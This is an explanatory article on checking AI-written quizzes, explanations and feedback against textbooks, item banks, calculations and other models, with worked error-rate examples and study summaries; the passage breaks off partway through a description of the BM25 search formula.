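# Checking AI-Written Teaching Material Against Trusted References and Tested Question Banks

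## What does it mean to check AI-written teaching material without another language model?

A language model is a system, trained on large amounts of text, that writes new text in answer to a prompt. Teachers, publishers and makers of tutoring software use such models to write explanations, hints, worksheets, test questions and feedback on homework. The models produce this material in seconds, but some of it is wrong.

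One way to catch mistakes in AI-written teaching material is to ask a second language model whether the text is right. The other is an external check, which compares the text with a source, rule, calculation or set of data outside the generator, the model that wrote the material. The source might be a textbook, and the data might come from a bank of questions that students have already answered. In practice the two approaches overlap, because many external checks also use a language model.

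### One question, five faults

Take a question for twelve-year-olds:

> A car travels 150 km in 2 hours. What is its average speed?
> (A) 75 km/h (B) 300 km/h (C) 148 km/h (D) 152 km/h
> Recorded answer: A. Explanation: average speed is distance divided by time.

In testing, the whole package is called an item, the recorded answer is its key, and the wrong options are distractors. According to the *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* from ETS, an American testing organisation, question writers often base distractors on common mistakes. Here a student who multiplies gets B, and one who subtracts or adds gets C or D.

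The item is sound, but small changes would break it in different ways. If the explanation defined average speed as the midpoint between the car's fastest and slowest speeds, it would teach a false fact, although the key would still be right. If the key were B, every student who divided correctly would lose the mark. If option C were "1.25 km per minute", the item would have two defensible answers, since that is the correct speed in other units. The item would be at the wrong level for a class that has not learned division, or for physics undergraduates, even though nothing in it is false.

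The last fault is harder to see. If the distractors were 75 kilograms, 75 litres and 75 degrees, a student could pick A by its unit without dividing. Scores would then depend on something other than the skill being tested, which the National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* lists as construct-irrelevant variance.

All of these problems have appeared in questions generated for real courses. In *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions*, An, Acharya and colleagues (2025) had models write multiple-choice questions for two university data science courses, with the lecture notes pasted into the prompt. One question asked for a slice of a three-by-three table of numbers, but none of the four options was correct. Another required knowing a programming attribute that the lectures had never mentioned. A question about the cost function of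 logistic regression offered both "log likelihood" and "cross-entropy", and a student could defend either. Another gave away its answer, Spark, by asking for the name of the engine discussed in the section "What is Spark?" About two thirds of the questions fell short of the instructors' objectives, so the instructors typically asked for at least fifteen to get five they could use. The usable questions seem to have helped students, who averaged 89% on a quiz after a week of practice with them and 73% after a week without, though the study did not assign students at random.

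Factual errors may be the smaller part of the problem. Ould Ismail, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated multiple-choice questions in clinical pathology*, had specialists review 260 questions that GPT-4 wrote for trainee doctors, some of them from supplied sources. The reviewers discarded 66. Of those, 28 were too easy, too hard or too esoteric, and 21 had the wrong focus or repeated other questions. Only 14 had problems of technical accuracy, including seven where the correct answer was missing from the options, so a perfect fact-checker would have passed most of the 66. A single specialist usually judged each question, and another panel might have discarded different ones. Both studies also used models old enough that their error rates should not be treated as current.

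### Evidence from outside the model

The outside evidence can come from a reference or an item bank. A reference is a curated text treated as authoritative in the check, such as a textbook, a curriculum or a clinical guideline. An item bank is a database of questions. ETS describes each record as holding a question and statistics from the people who have answered it. The bank counts as validated when experts have also reviewed its contents.

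The most important of those statistics are difficulty and discrimination. The simplest measure of difficulty is the share of students who answer an item correctly. Discrimination is how well the item separates stronger students from weaker ones. If 90% of the strongest students in a year group get the speed question right and 30% of the weakest do, it discriminates well. With the wrong key, the pattern would probably reverse, because the students who can divide would lose the mark. Estimating these statistics from students' answers is called calibration, and large testing programmes do it with a formula that links a student's ability to the chance of a right answer.

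*Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions compared with human-authored items* found no significant difference in difficulty or discrimination between generated and human-written questions. However, experts oversaw the writing of the generated questions, and the single-centre study used only 48 medical imaging questions, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

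Different faults call for different evidence:

| Fault | Outside evidence that could expose it | What it would look like in the speed question |
|---|---|---|
| False fact in an explanation | Textbook or other reference | The book defines average speed as distance over time |
| Wrong key, or no correct option | Calculation; students' answers | 150 ÷ 2 = 75; the best students lose the mark |
| Two defensible answers | Calculation; students' answers | 1.25 × 60 = 75; strong students split between A and C |
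| Content outside the course | Curriculum or lecture notes | The syllabus for that year has no unit on speed |
| Wrong level | Curriculum; difficulty of similar banked items; students' answers | Nearly everyone gets it right, or nearly no one does |
| Wording gives the answer away | Written rules about options; students' answers | Only one option has a unit of speed |
| Item measures a different skill | Students' results on banked items for the intended skill | Success on it goes with reading scores more than with arithmetic |

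Students' answers appear in most of the rows, but they are available only after someone has answered the question. They also miss the first fault almost entirely, because an explanation that students read after answering can't affect their scores on that item. A calculator can check the answer key immediately but can't check the level. A reference or question bank is useful only where it contains something to compare the new material with, a limit called coverage.

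### How to count a check's mistakes

A check makes a false acceptance when it passes material that is wrong, and a false rejection when it flags material that is sound. The more familiar term "false positive" is ambiguous here. For a flaw detector, it means a sound item that was flagged, but NCME uses it for a test taker whose score meets a standard that the test taker does not actually meet.

A worked case comes from Moore and Diana (2026), in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, a review of research on automated item checking. Gérard and colleagues had language models answer clinical pharmacology questions. When two models gave the same answer and it differed from the key, the item went to a person for review. That is a check by model opinion, but the arithmetic is the same for any check. The review gives the rates for 87 questions, and only one set of whole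 numbers fits them:

| | Check flags the item | Check passes the item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item is defective | 6 | 11 (false acceptances) | 17 |
| Item is sound | 5 (false rejections) | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 11 | 76 | 87 |

Three measures follow from the table:

- Sensitivity is the share of defective items that the check catches: 6 ÷ 17, or 35%.
- Specificity is the share of sound items that it passes: 65 ÷ 70, or 93%.
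- Precision is the share of flags that are deserved: 6 ÷ 11, or about 55%.

About half the flags point to a real defect, so they are reasonably useful to a reviewer. But 11 of the 17 defective questions passed the check, so a teacher who assumed that a pass meant no defects would use those 11.

Overall accuracy does not show this. The check was right on 71 of 87 questions (82%), but a check that never flagged anything would have scored 80%. Moore and Diana make the same point about SAQUET, a question-checking toolkit that Moore helped to write. SAQUET tests each item against 19 flaws. It agreed with human labels on 94.13% of 5,149 such decisions, but flagging nothing would have scored 93.09%.

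Precision also depends on the share of bad items in the batch. Suppose the pharmacology check caught bad items and wrongly flagged good ones at the same rates on 300 new items, of which 200 were bad, roughly the proportion in the data science courses. It would catch about 71 of the bad items and wrongly flag about 7 good ones, so precision would rise to 91%. But it would also pass 129 bad items along with 93 good ones, so about 58% of the approved items would be defective. Anyone who reports a precision figure should also report the share of bad items.

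### Writing from sources, checking against them, and asking for an opinion

Three different practices get described as grounding or verifying AI-written material.

The first is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of references and gives the language model the passages it finds to write from. *Stan* (2026) describes a RAG assistant for a thermodynamics course. The assistant finds the sections of the course textbook relevant to a student's question and instructs the model to answer only from them. This probably improves the answer, but nothing compares the finished answer with the textbook.

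*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) points out that models still generate claims that the retrieved passages do not support, even with the relevant evidence in the prompt. The data science questions were an example, since every one came from a prompt that contained the lecture notes. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes how a model may answer from what it learned in training and then attach a plausible source that played no part in the answer, so a citation does not prove that the answer came from the cited source. Even text that follows its source faithfully can be false, and *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) lists outdated sources, biased collections and badly matched passages among the causes.

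Checking a statement against sources after it has been written means finding the relevant passage and determining whether it supports or contradicts the statement. *EvidenceRL* (2026) treats this as a separate line of research from retrieval and notes that verification alone does not change how a model writes. A person or a further step still has to correct or remove any statements the check flags.

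The third practice is to ask a model for its own assessment. *Ambiguity Detection in Medical Exams via Large Language Models* (Lombardi, Destere and colleagues, 2026) gave 264 exam questions to four models, told them to rely only on their prior knowledge, and treated wrong and conflicting answers as signs of ambiguity. On 78 of the questions, at least two models gave different wrong answers and the models' scores were widely scattered. Those questions could be badly worded, but they could equally be hard, and the models' answers alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

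Many methods fall in between, using a language model to check answers against outside evidence. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026), a language model judges answers only by comparing them with a correct answer it is given, which is a much narrower task than deciding what is true. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a grounding test in which models are told to answer only from a supplied document, and other language models then judge whether they did.

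A trial in *TEAS* (Syed, 2026), a proposed standard for trustworthy educational AI, shows how easily the three are confused. Under the standard, content should be traceable to approved sources. To support the standard, Syed gave a small model a structured index of a document on machine-learning methods and compared it with larger models, two of which had the document alone. Another language model scored the answers. On five questions, the small model averaged 13.8 points out of 15, against 11.6 for the largest. The largest model scored slightly higher on factual accuracy, 3.0 to 2.8. The small model scored higher on citations, output format and teaching style, but full marks for citations required index references that only it could supply. Syed also founded the company behind the indexing tool. The trial is evidence that an index improves citations, but it provides little evidence on whether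 grounding makes teaching material more accurate.

### How much language model is left in a "non-LLM" check

Some checks use no language model at all, such as searching a textbook for an exact phrase, working out a question's difficulty from a spreadsheet of students' answers, or doing a calculation. *Deploying AI for Signal Processing education* (2025) recommends established packages such as SciPy and MATLAB as references for computed content, along with the looser method of having one model cross-check another. According to Syed, Khan Academy also had to give its GPT-4 tutor a separate calculator. But something still has to turn a word problem into a sum before a calculator can help.

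The next group is models that learn from text but do not write it. An embedding model turns a passage into a list of numbers, so that software can find passages with similar meaning even when the words differ. An entailment model takes a passage and a statement and predicts whether the passage, if true, makes the statement true. Some of these models are small and specialised, but *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) presents search models built on a large language model, the biggest with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A product that searches by embedding may therefore contain a language model even if it has no chatbot.

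Hybrid checkers, which use a language model for only some steps, are common. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a language model to extract the separate claims from a text and an entailment model about a twentieth of its size to judge them. If the language model drops or garbles a claim, the entailment model can't check the original. Splitting the work may still be worthwhile. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) took 100 questions with known answers and introduced more and more errors into the answers. A language model that split the text into sentences, paired with an entailment model that classified them, tracked the increase in errors better than language models acting as judges. One of those judges had only 4 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the strongest current models. SAQUET, a different kind of hybrid, checks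 for 19 flaws. It uses only text patterns for eight, other language-processing tools for five, and a language model to confirm the remaining six.

Some software retrieves passages from a trusted textbook and gives them to an LLM judge, a language model that rates or corrects generated material. The evidence is external, but a language model still makes the judgment. Whether this check counts as independent depends on whether the evidence or the judgment is more likely to fail.

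Labels are even harder to trust for "decision models", a newer class of product that can look like an alternative to LLM judges because it returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers and writes no text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two of them on essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies that people had already scored. One of the two, Perplexity's Decider, is a 27-billion-parameter language model with further training. Where the Decider was most confidently wrong, 86.5% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated its error, compared with the paper's estimate of 47.9% if the mistakes were independent. Some of that overlap may come from the human scores, since raters can follow conventions that aren't in the written instructions. But on these figures, a school that added the Decider to an LLM judge as a second opinion would mostly get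 the same opinion again.

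## Why not leave the checking to the model, the student or the teacher?

External checks take effort to set up, because somebody has to choose a textbook, write the rules or obtain a question bank. A student, a teacher and a language model are usually already available, and any of them might catch a wrong answer. Whether they do depends a lot on the kind of error and whether anyone is looking for it.

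### How many errors there are to find

Published error rates for AI-written questions vary too widely to summarize in one number. *Validity of AI-generated multiple-choice questions in medical education*, a systematic review of 71 studies up to February 2026, found rates from under 1% to 45%. Differences in models, subjects and definitions of an error probably account for much of the spread. Most of the studies relied on experts reading the questions and did not test them on learners.

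A single model can also be reliable on one question and consistently wrong on another. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, gave GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, 46 multiple-choice questions from two standard physics tests, submitting each question 100 times. The model chose the right option in 76% of the mechanics trials and 57% of the electricity and magnetism trials. It was right every time on 22 questions and never right on five. The researchers submitted the questions as screenshots, and misread diagrams may explain some of the failures, so the averages are a poor guide to performance on plain-text questions.

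Older figures are of historical interest only. In *Learning gain differences between ChatGPT and human tutor generated algebra hints*, Pardos and Bhandari (2023) rejected 12 of 40 hints (30%) from the December 2022 version of ChatGPT, all for wrong mathematics. Checking the 40 hints took less than 19 minutes, or about half a minute each, which is relevant to claims that a checking system saves time. Both researchers later worked on a trial that left the errors in to find out how incorrect feedback affects learners.

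### Students

*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested whether learners catch a chatbot's mistakes. The researchers built a chatbot for introductory statistics, placed it in a setting like an online course, and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics the learners were studying. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems. They could ask the chatbot for help, and they also had an online textbook and web search. A button under every reply let them report a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus for reports.

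Learners had on average about a 15% chance of successfully reporting a chatbot's error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from Li's university. Participants who met the errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for those whose chatbot made no errors. Some people may have noticed a mistake without reporting it, so 15% could understate how many noticed, but the practice scores suggest that most participants missed the errors.

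The study was quasi-experimental, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers used statistical modelling to estimate the effect of the errors themselves. A gap of 30 points or more would still be hard to explain by such differences.

The interviews help explain the result. Many participants checked a reply only if it clashed with what they already believed. That is sensible for an expert, but a beginner who has no beliefs yet about standard deviations has nothing to compare the reply with. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did. Participants who trusted it less reported its errors correctly more often. People with little experience of chatbots and non-native speakers of English were less likely to report errors, while errors lowered the practice scores of women and of learners with less prior knowledge more than those of other participants. Li suggests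 withholding the chatbot until students have learned the basics, and perhaps using it for revision before a test.

*When LLMs Hallucinate*, a randomised trial by Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues presented at the same conference, seems at first to contradict all this. The researchers divided 252 learners on an open-source maths platform into four groups. Over twelve problems, one group received AI-written feedback that was always correct, a second received feedback that was wrong half the time, a third received feedback that was always wrong, and the fourth received none. Learners answered the same questions before and after, and the researchers measured how much they improved.

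The groups with fully correct and fully wrong feedback both improved, and both improved significantly more than the group with none. Learners whose feedback was always wrong also spent longer on the tasks and reported more confusion than those without feedback. The researchers' explanation is that these learners noticed the mistakes, slowed down and thought harder about the mathematics. Learners did rate the feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors, and those who already knew more were better at this. (The published summary gives two opposite accounts of how useful learners found the wrong feedback, so that measure supports neither side.)

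The two studies are easier to reconcile than they look, partly because they measured different things. Li's figures are scores on practice problems while the error could still mislead students, whereas Steinbach and colleagues compared scores before and after a lesson. A student can be misled at first, work out why, and still score higher after the lesson than before it.

The errors also differed greatly in how easy they were to notice. A learner whose feedback is wrong twelve times out of twelve learns to distrust it. Li's team, by contrast, designed each error around the topic the participant was trying to learn, where a beginner has the least knowledge to compare it with.

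The group whose feedback was wrong half the time is closer to real life, and it did not show a significant gain. That may be chance, since a non-significant result does not prove there was no effect. But it fits the explanation about noticing, because a learner can neither rely on nor ignore feedback that is right half the time. Most AI-written material that reaches a classroom is presumably more accurate than that, which makes each remaining error more surprising.

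Students can do much better when their only task is to judge a solution. Deutsch and Oca also showed 38 engineering students four of GPT-5.1's physics solutions, two of them wrong, and asked whether each was correct. The students had taken or were taking a relevant course, and the survey had already asked how confident they were about spotting AI errors. They rejected the wrong solutions 70 times out of 76, a false acceptance rate of 7.9%, but they also rejected the correct ones 16 times out of 76, or 21.1%.

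Evidence from four problems at one university is weak, but the contrast with Li's result makes sense. These students knew the physics, they had been told to look for mistakes, and half of what they saw was wrong. None of this is true for a thirteen-year-old reading an explanation of fractions at home. Students who used AI more often also did somewhat worse at the task, so using chatbots more may not make students better at judging them.

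Some students doubt that they can spot AI errors. In a survey from a course that replaced lectures with weekly closed-book tests, 7 of 18 students said they could only sometimes or rarely tell when an AI explanation was wrong, and 9 said they only sometimes or rarely thought for themselves before asking AI (*Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning*, 2026).

### Teachers

A teacher knows the subject and so avoids the problem that caused most of Li's participants to fail. The more likely difficulties are a lack of time and the temptation to approve a draft that already looks finished.

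Menze, Radović and Seidel ran a study in 2026 with 19 teachers and 152 multiple-choice questions, some of which the teachers wrote with help from several AI agents. Moore and Diana report in their review that the AI-supported questions received more flags for item-writing flaws, and that teachers interacted less with the material when they had AI support. The study's title attributes the extra flaws to automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever an automated system proposes.

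Moore and Diana are not convinced that the design can show this. The tasks came in a fixed order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the later ones. Teachers chose whether to edit, and those who did may have differed from those who didn't. An AI also assigned the flaw labels, and on the 30 questions that people rated too, its labels disagreed with the human consensus about 16% of the time. That is a lot of disagreement if flaws were as rare as in the SAQUET data, where a checker that flagged nothing would disagree with people on only 7% of labels. The study is a reason to worry about quick approval by teachers, but it can't show how many flaws this causes.

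Research on marking raises a similar worry. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* quotes the researcher Professor Megalokonomou as saying that the people promoting AI in schools "may be the least likely to catch its errors". Checking a grade differs from checking a worksheet, but in both cases a busy person may have to overrule something that looks complete.

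Sometimes the first person to read the material carefully is a parent. In August 2026 a parent at Farnsley Middle School in Louisville, Kentucky, found bizarre errors in the students' planners, Schanie reported in *'Venecky' instead of Kentucky* for the local station WDRB. Parents suspected AI, and the school district warned families. *Welcome to 'Mane'?* (Burns, 2026), published in a Maine newspaper, reported that the material included a map of the United States that misspelled Maine. Just over a week after the first story, Schanie's *New records show Farnsley Middle School designed seemingly AI-generated agenda* reported that the school had designed the planner itself. The school was one of only three in the district to print its own.

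Houston had a similar case the following month. *As Schools Lean on Ai, HISD Parents Find ‘Misinformation’ in School Classwork* (2026), local radio station KTRH's summary of another report, mentions a map with misspelled or invented places and a story whose characters' names changed partway through.

Two anecdotes don't establish an error rate, but they do show that material can reach children without anyone at the school reading it closely, since a glance would have caught "Venecky". They also show that parents are likely to find errors that are obvious to any adult, such as a misspelled state. A wrong answer key in a chemistry quiz is harder to spot because it looks just like a right one.

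### Language models

Jean Burk, the education writer whom KTRH interviewed about the Houston case, recommended a quality review in which the teacher goes back to the AI and asks it to audit the work. This advice is easy to follow, and plenty of software already does this automatically.

In an early test in dentistry, Wu and colleagues collected 43 defective questions from a project in which GPT-4 wrote and refined exam questions. Two experts identified 44 flaws in them, and GPT-4 found only 12 (27%), according to Moore and Diana. It caught all seven duplicates but only five of the other 37 flaws: three of the eight involving bad distractors, one of the six wrong or missing answers, and one of the 23 questions that had strayed off topic. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model would surely do better on wrong answers. The study included no sound questions, so it couldn't measure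 how often the model would have flagged one by mistake.

Whether teaching material stays on topic and teaches the right thing may remain harder to judge than whether it is correct. In another study from the same review, Aydin and colleagues compared three language models with a panel of experts on 85 internal medicine questions. Two of the models agreed almost perfectly with the experts on whether a question was negatively worded ("Which of these is *not* …"), scoring 0.90 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The models scored between 0.12 and 0.38 on whether the question matched the course's learning objectives.

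Duan, Nwanganga and Wang tested a newer system in *CODE-GEN*. GPT-4.1 wrote multiple-choice questions on introductory Python, using instructors' own examples. GPT-5-mini, which could run code and do exact arithmetic, then checked each question on seven points, such as whether the marked answer was right and whether the wrong options were plausible. Six experienced programming teachers reviewed 288 questions and agreed or disagreed with each of GPT-5-mini's verdicts.

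On five of the seven points, at least 92% of questions were approved by both the checker and the teacher. These points included whether the code and the marked answer were valid, which running the program helps to check. The checker was less reliable at judging distractors. In 45 of the 288 questions (15.6%), it approved distractors that the teacher thought poor. One teacher called a set of wrong options "obviously wrong" and proposed others based on a real confusion among beginners, who mix up removing a list item by position with removing it by value.

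The headline rates overstate how well the checker caught poor distractors. Both parties approved the distractors in 230 questions, the checker wrongly approved them in another 45, and it rejected them in the remaining 13. Even if all 13 rejections were right, the checker caught only 13 of 58 sets of poor distractors, or 22%.

The comparison may also overstate how well the model did. The teachers saw the model's verdict beside each question while they judged, which could have nudged them towards agreeing, and only one teacher rated each question. Some of the checker's mistakes were simple mix-ups. When the correct answer was the number 2, it worked out that the code printed 2, but then took this to mean the second option and rejected a correct question.

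A larger experiment used only models as judges. Yuan An's *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), a study at Drexel University, started with 1,071 official multiple-choice questions from the maths section of the SAT, the American college admissions test. Two models, Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5-nano, each wrote a matching set from passages in open textbooks. The same two models then scored all three sets on 24 criteria, from 1 to 5, without being told where a question came from. The comparison used about a thousand questions from each set.

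| Questions | Mean score from Gemini | Mean score from GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Official SAT | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Written by Gemini | 4.89 | 4.68 |
| Written by GPT | 4.82 | 4.66 |

Both judges ranked the official, expert-vetted questions below those written by two small, inexpensive models. The study cautions that the new questions may have ranked higher simply because they matched the judges' preferred phrasing and format. The differences are also tiny. Changing the judge moved a set's average by 0.16 to 0.21 points, more than changing the author ever did.

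Part of the gap arose because the researcher converted the official questions from PDF to plain text, which lost some of their graphs and tables. When a question referred to "the graph above", the Gemini judge apparently treated the missing graph as invented content. It gave the official set 4.18 for avoiding invented content and 4.32 for matching the textbook, and gave the AI-written sets about 4.9 on both. Without those two criteria, Gemini's averages would be about 4.85 for the official questions, 4.89 for its own and 4.82 for GPT's, which would put the official set ahead of GPT's.

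A more basic problem is that the scores do little to separate good questions from bad ones, because both models gave full marks so often. Gemini did so on at least 88% of the individual ratings for every set, and GPT on about three quarters. An AI system had also drawn up the 24 criteria, so language models wrote the questions, marked them and set the mark scheme.

Asking a model to fix the faults it finds can also introduce new ones. In a study that Moore and Diana describe, Balepur and colleagues had three models revise questions from TruthfulQA, a set used for testing AI systems, after a tool called BenchMarker had listed the flaws. BenchMarker found at least two flaws in 97% of the questions before revision and in 64–68% afterwards, but it also found new flaws in 56–68% of the revised questions. Because the tool did the counting both times, these figures don't show how many of the old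 or new flaws a teacher would recognise.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own writing more highly than it deserves. The SAT study offers a rough test, because each model judged both models' questions. Both scored Gemini's questions higher, Gemini by 0.07 points and GPT by 0.02, so only Gemini scored its own questions higher. The 0.05-point difference could be a slight bias in Gemini towards its own work or just a difference in how the two judges use the scale. Both judges also scored AI-written questions higher than official ones, so if there is a bias, swapping one model for another may not remove it.

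Models that share errors are a greater danger than models that share tastes. The clinical pharmacology check wrongly flagged five sound questions, and each time two different models had made the same mistake. Anyone who took their agreement as proof would have replaced five correct keys with wrong ones.

The physics trials by Deutsch and Oca show the same thing within a single model. On two mechanics questions, GPT-5.1 gave the same wrong answer in all 100 trials. A popular way to catch errors is to run a model several times and see whether its answers agree, but on those questions they would have agreed every time. The two wrong solutions in the student survey came from similar questions, on which the model made the same mistake in most trials, yet 36 of the 38 students rejected one solution and 34 rejected the other. The students were useful because their mistakes differed from the model's,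 even though, as far as anyone knows, they were hardly better at physics overall.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model writes 1,000 questions and 8% of them, or 80, are wrong. A checker that misses 20% of errors lets 16 of the 80 through. Now suppose that the checker is closely related to the generator, and that half of the generator's errors come from things that both models have wrong. It misses all of those, and it still misses 20% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is

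0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 20% = 60%

and 48 wrong questions get through. The table assumes, to keep things simple, that neither checker flags any sound questions.

| | No check | Independent checker (misses 20%) | Related checker (misses 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong questions flagged | 0 | 64 | 32 |
| Wrong questions passed | 80 | 16 | 48 |
| Share of passed questions that are wrong | 8.0% | 1.7% | 5.0% |

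The related checker flags half as many questions. To a teacher who sees only the flags, its batch looks better, although it contains three times as many undetected errors. Testing the checker on another author's mistakes wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it might miss only 20% of those. Its miss rate has to be measured on errors made by the generator it will check.

The same reasoning applies to a second opinion. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss about 4%, or 3 of the 80 wrong questions. If the second checker misses exactly the same errors as the first, all 16 get through and the school has paid for a check that caught nothing new. Real pairs fall in between. Rao and Callison-Burch found an 86.5% overlap between LLM judges and the Decider, and at that rate about 14 of the 16 would get through. However, that overlap was measured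 only on the Decider's most confident errors, which are probably the ones that models share most.

The 8%, 20% and 60% are only examples. The measured miss rates above are higher, at 73% in the dental study and at least 78% for poor distractors in CODE-GEN. Those figures come from older or smaller models, and distractor quality is partly a matter of opinion. A strong current model may well miss far fewer than 20% of wrong keys in school mathematics.

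A checker from outside the generator's model family isn't necessarily independent. Two companies' models may have learned the same popular misconception from the same web pages, and a tired teacher can miss the same fluent but false sentence that a model would. Independence depends on where the mistakes come from, and the only way to measure it is to count how often two checkers miss the same errors.

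### Where a model's verdict is worth more

A language model can still be useful as a checker, because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, a student needs a method to solve *x*² − 5*x* + 6 = 0, but can check that *x* = 2 is a solution just by substituting 2 for *x* and seeing that 4 − 10 + 6 is zero.

Something similar happens with facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on sentences that stated them. Tests during training showed that the models learned to recognise a correct answer and reject a wrong one before they could produce the answer. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the old answers collapsed, while the ability to recognise them declined more slowly. In principle, then,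 a model could write a wrong date in a worksheet and still reject it when asked directly whether it is correct.

The advantage depends on how often a fact appears in the training data. Davidson and colleagues also asked leading models, including GPT 5.4, about past share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. The models could neither produce nor recognise the right answer when coverage was very thin, and could do both when it was plentiful. In between, they were better at recognising the answer than producing it. For teaching material, this suggests that having a model check its work will help least with obscure local history, and will add little on the boiling point of water, which the model would probably have got right the first time.

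Even in the middle range, the size of the benefit depends on the wrong answers in the test. As Davidson and colleagues point out, rejecting a fruit as the capital of France is far easier than rejecting another European city. Their main tests used wrong answers that somebody else had supplied. A generator's own wrong answer is a harder case, because the generator has already produced it as a plausible answer.

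They also give a checker no credit for always returning the more common verdict. If 8% of questions are wrong, a checker that passes every question is right 92% of the time, so a checker would have to be right more often than that to be of any use.

Models may also fail to reject facts that are out of date. When the researchers retrained their models on a new answer to an old question, the models produced the new answer but still accepted both. New information rarely comes with a statement that the old information is now false. A model trained on two editions of a clinical guideline might therefore write the current dose correctly and still approve a worksheet that gives the old one.

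Language models are more reliable judges when they are given a correct answer to compare against. In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt, 2026), an expert answered 170 real questions from students learning Python. A language model then compared other answers with the expert's and scored each from 0 to 5 by how many of the main teaching points it covered. On 100 trial answers that an expert had also scored, the model gave the same score 55% of the time and came within one point 91.66% of the time.

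Those figures are probably somewhat generous, because the team had used expert scores on trial answers of this kind to improve the judge's instructions. The judge is also often a point out, which makes it too coarse to settle a close call about a single explanation, though it is good enough to compare systems. In that comparison, the best models' answers did better than the replies that busy teaching staff had given during the course, which is a fair reason not to assume that the human answer is the safe one.

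The judge still needed the expert's answer to every question. An expert can write 170 answers for a trial, but would struggle to write one for every explanation a chatbot gives in a school year. A textbook already contains many of those answers, but software can use them only if it can find the right passage and tell whether the chatbot's explanation agrees with it.

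## How is a generated statement checked against a textbook or curriculum?

To check an explanation against a textbook, software divides the book into passages and splits the explanation into single statements. It then searches the book for the passages closest to each statement and decides whether each passage supports the statement, contradicts it or is irrelevant to it. Finally, it combines those verdicts and passes the statement, flags it or declines to judge. A language model can do almost any of these steps, and simpler methods exist for most of them, though they usually perform somewhat worse.

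Suppose a model writes this for a biology class:

> Plants make their own food by photosynthesis. In this process they take in oxygen and release carbon dioxide.

The second sentence has the two gases the wrong way round. Suppose also that the class uses an open textbook, one that anyone may copy and adapt, with these sentences in two different chapters:

> During photosynthesis, plants take in carbon dioxide and release oxygen.

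> During respiration, plants take in oxygen and release carbon dioxide.

Both are true, because plants respire as animals do. The textbook therefore contains almost the same wording as the mistake, and a checker has to work out that the textbook's wording describes a different process.

### Preparing the book

Someone first has to choose the reference. *TEACHMATEGPT* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes science questions in Bangla for Class 8 in Bangladesh. The system was given only the official national textbook, with no third-party notes, commercial question banks or general web pages. *A model for improving the accuracy of educational content* (Talaver and Vakaliuk, 2025) presents a checker for workplace training material that also searches Google and Wikipedia. A wider collection covers more statements but includes sources that nobody at the school has approved.

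The next step is to divide the text into passages. Short passages are easier to match to a single statement, while long ones keep a sentence close to the heading that explains it. TeachMateGPT stores its 156-page textbook as 793 passages in three sizes, of up to 3,600, 1,900 and 1,100 characters. Neighbouring passages overlap, so a boundary is less likely to separate a sentence from its context.

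A program can split a textbook into passages using only headings and character counts, and it loses little if the publisher supplies the book as digital text. Scanned pages are harder. Faria and colleagues used GPT-4o to read pages that contained no usable text. A language model may therefore have transcribed part of the trusted reference, so someone should proofread its formulas and numbers. Ordinary character-recognition software avoids the language model but tends to struggle with equations. Text-only systems can't use diagrams directly. TeachMateGPT turns them into words or drops them, so a circuit diagram can't serve as evidence.

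### Splitting the explanation into statements

A sentence can contain one true claim and one false one, so a checker needs to separate them. Talaver and Vakaliuk prompt GPT-4o-mini to extract claims that each contain a single fact and enough context to search for. A good extraction from the biology example would be "During photosynthesis, plants take in oxygen and release carbon dioxide". (A strict one would make a separate statement for each gas, but keeping them together makes the sums below shorter.)

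The simplest way to split the text without a language model is to cut it at full stops. In this case, that produces "In this process they take in oxygen and release carbon dioxide", which no longer mentions plants or photosynthesis. The respiration chapter then seems to confirm the statement, which is false of photosynthesis. A program can reduce the problem by attaching the previous sentence or the section heading to each statement, but the extra words may make the search return the wrong passage.

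Language models also lose context. Talaver and Vakaliuk report that their system sometimes missed claims and left others too vague to look up, such as a statement that "the crisis" had affected the economy, with no indication of which crisis.

Test questions have to be turned into statements before they can be checked. If an item asks which gas plants take in during photosynthesis and its key wrongly says oxygen, the software has to combine the two into "Plants take in oxygen during photosynthesis". A template can do this when every question has the same form, but freely worded questions usually need a language model. The software should also convert the distractors, because if the textbook supports a statement made from one, the item may have two correct answers.

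### Searching by words

BM25, a formula from the 1990s that search software still uses widely, scores each passage by the words it shares with the statement. For every word in the statement, it calculates

IDF × *f* × (*k* + 1) ÷ (*f* + *k* × (1 − *b* + *b* × *L* ÷ *A*))

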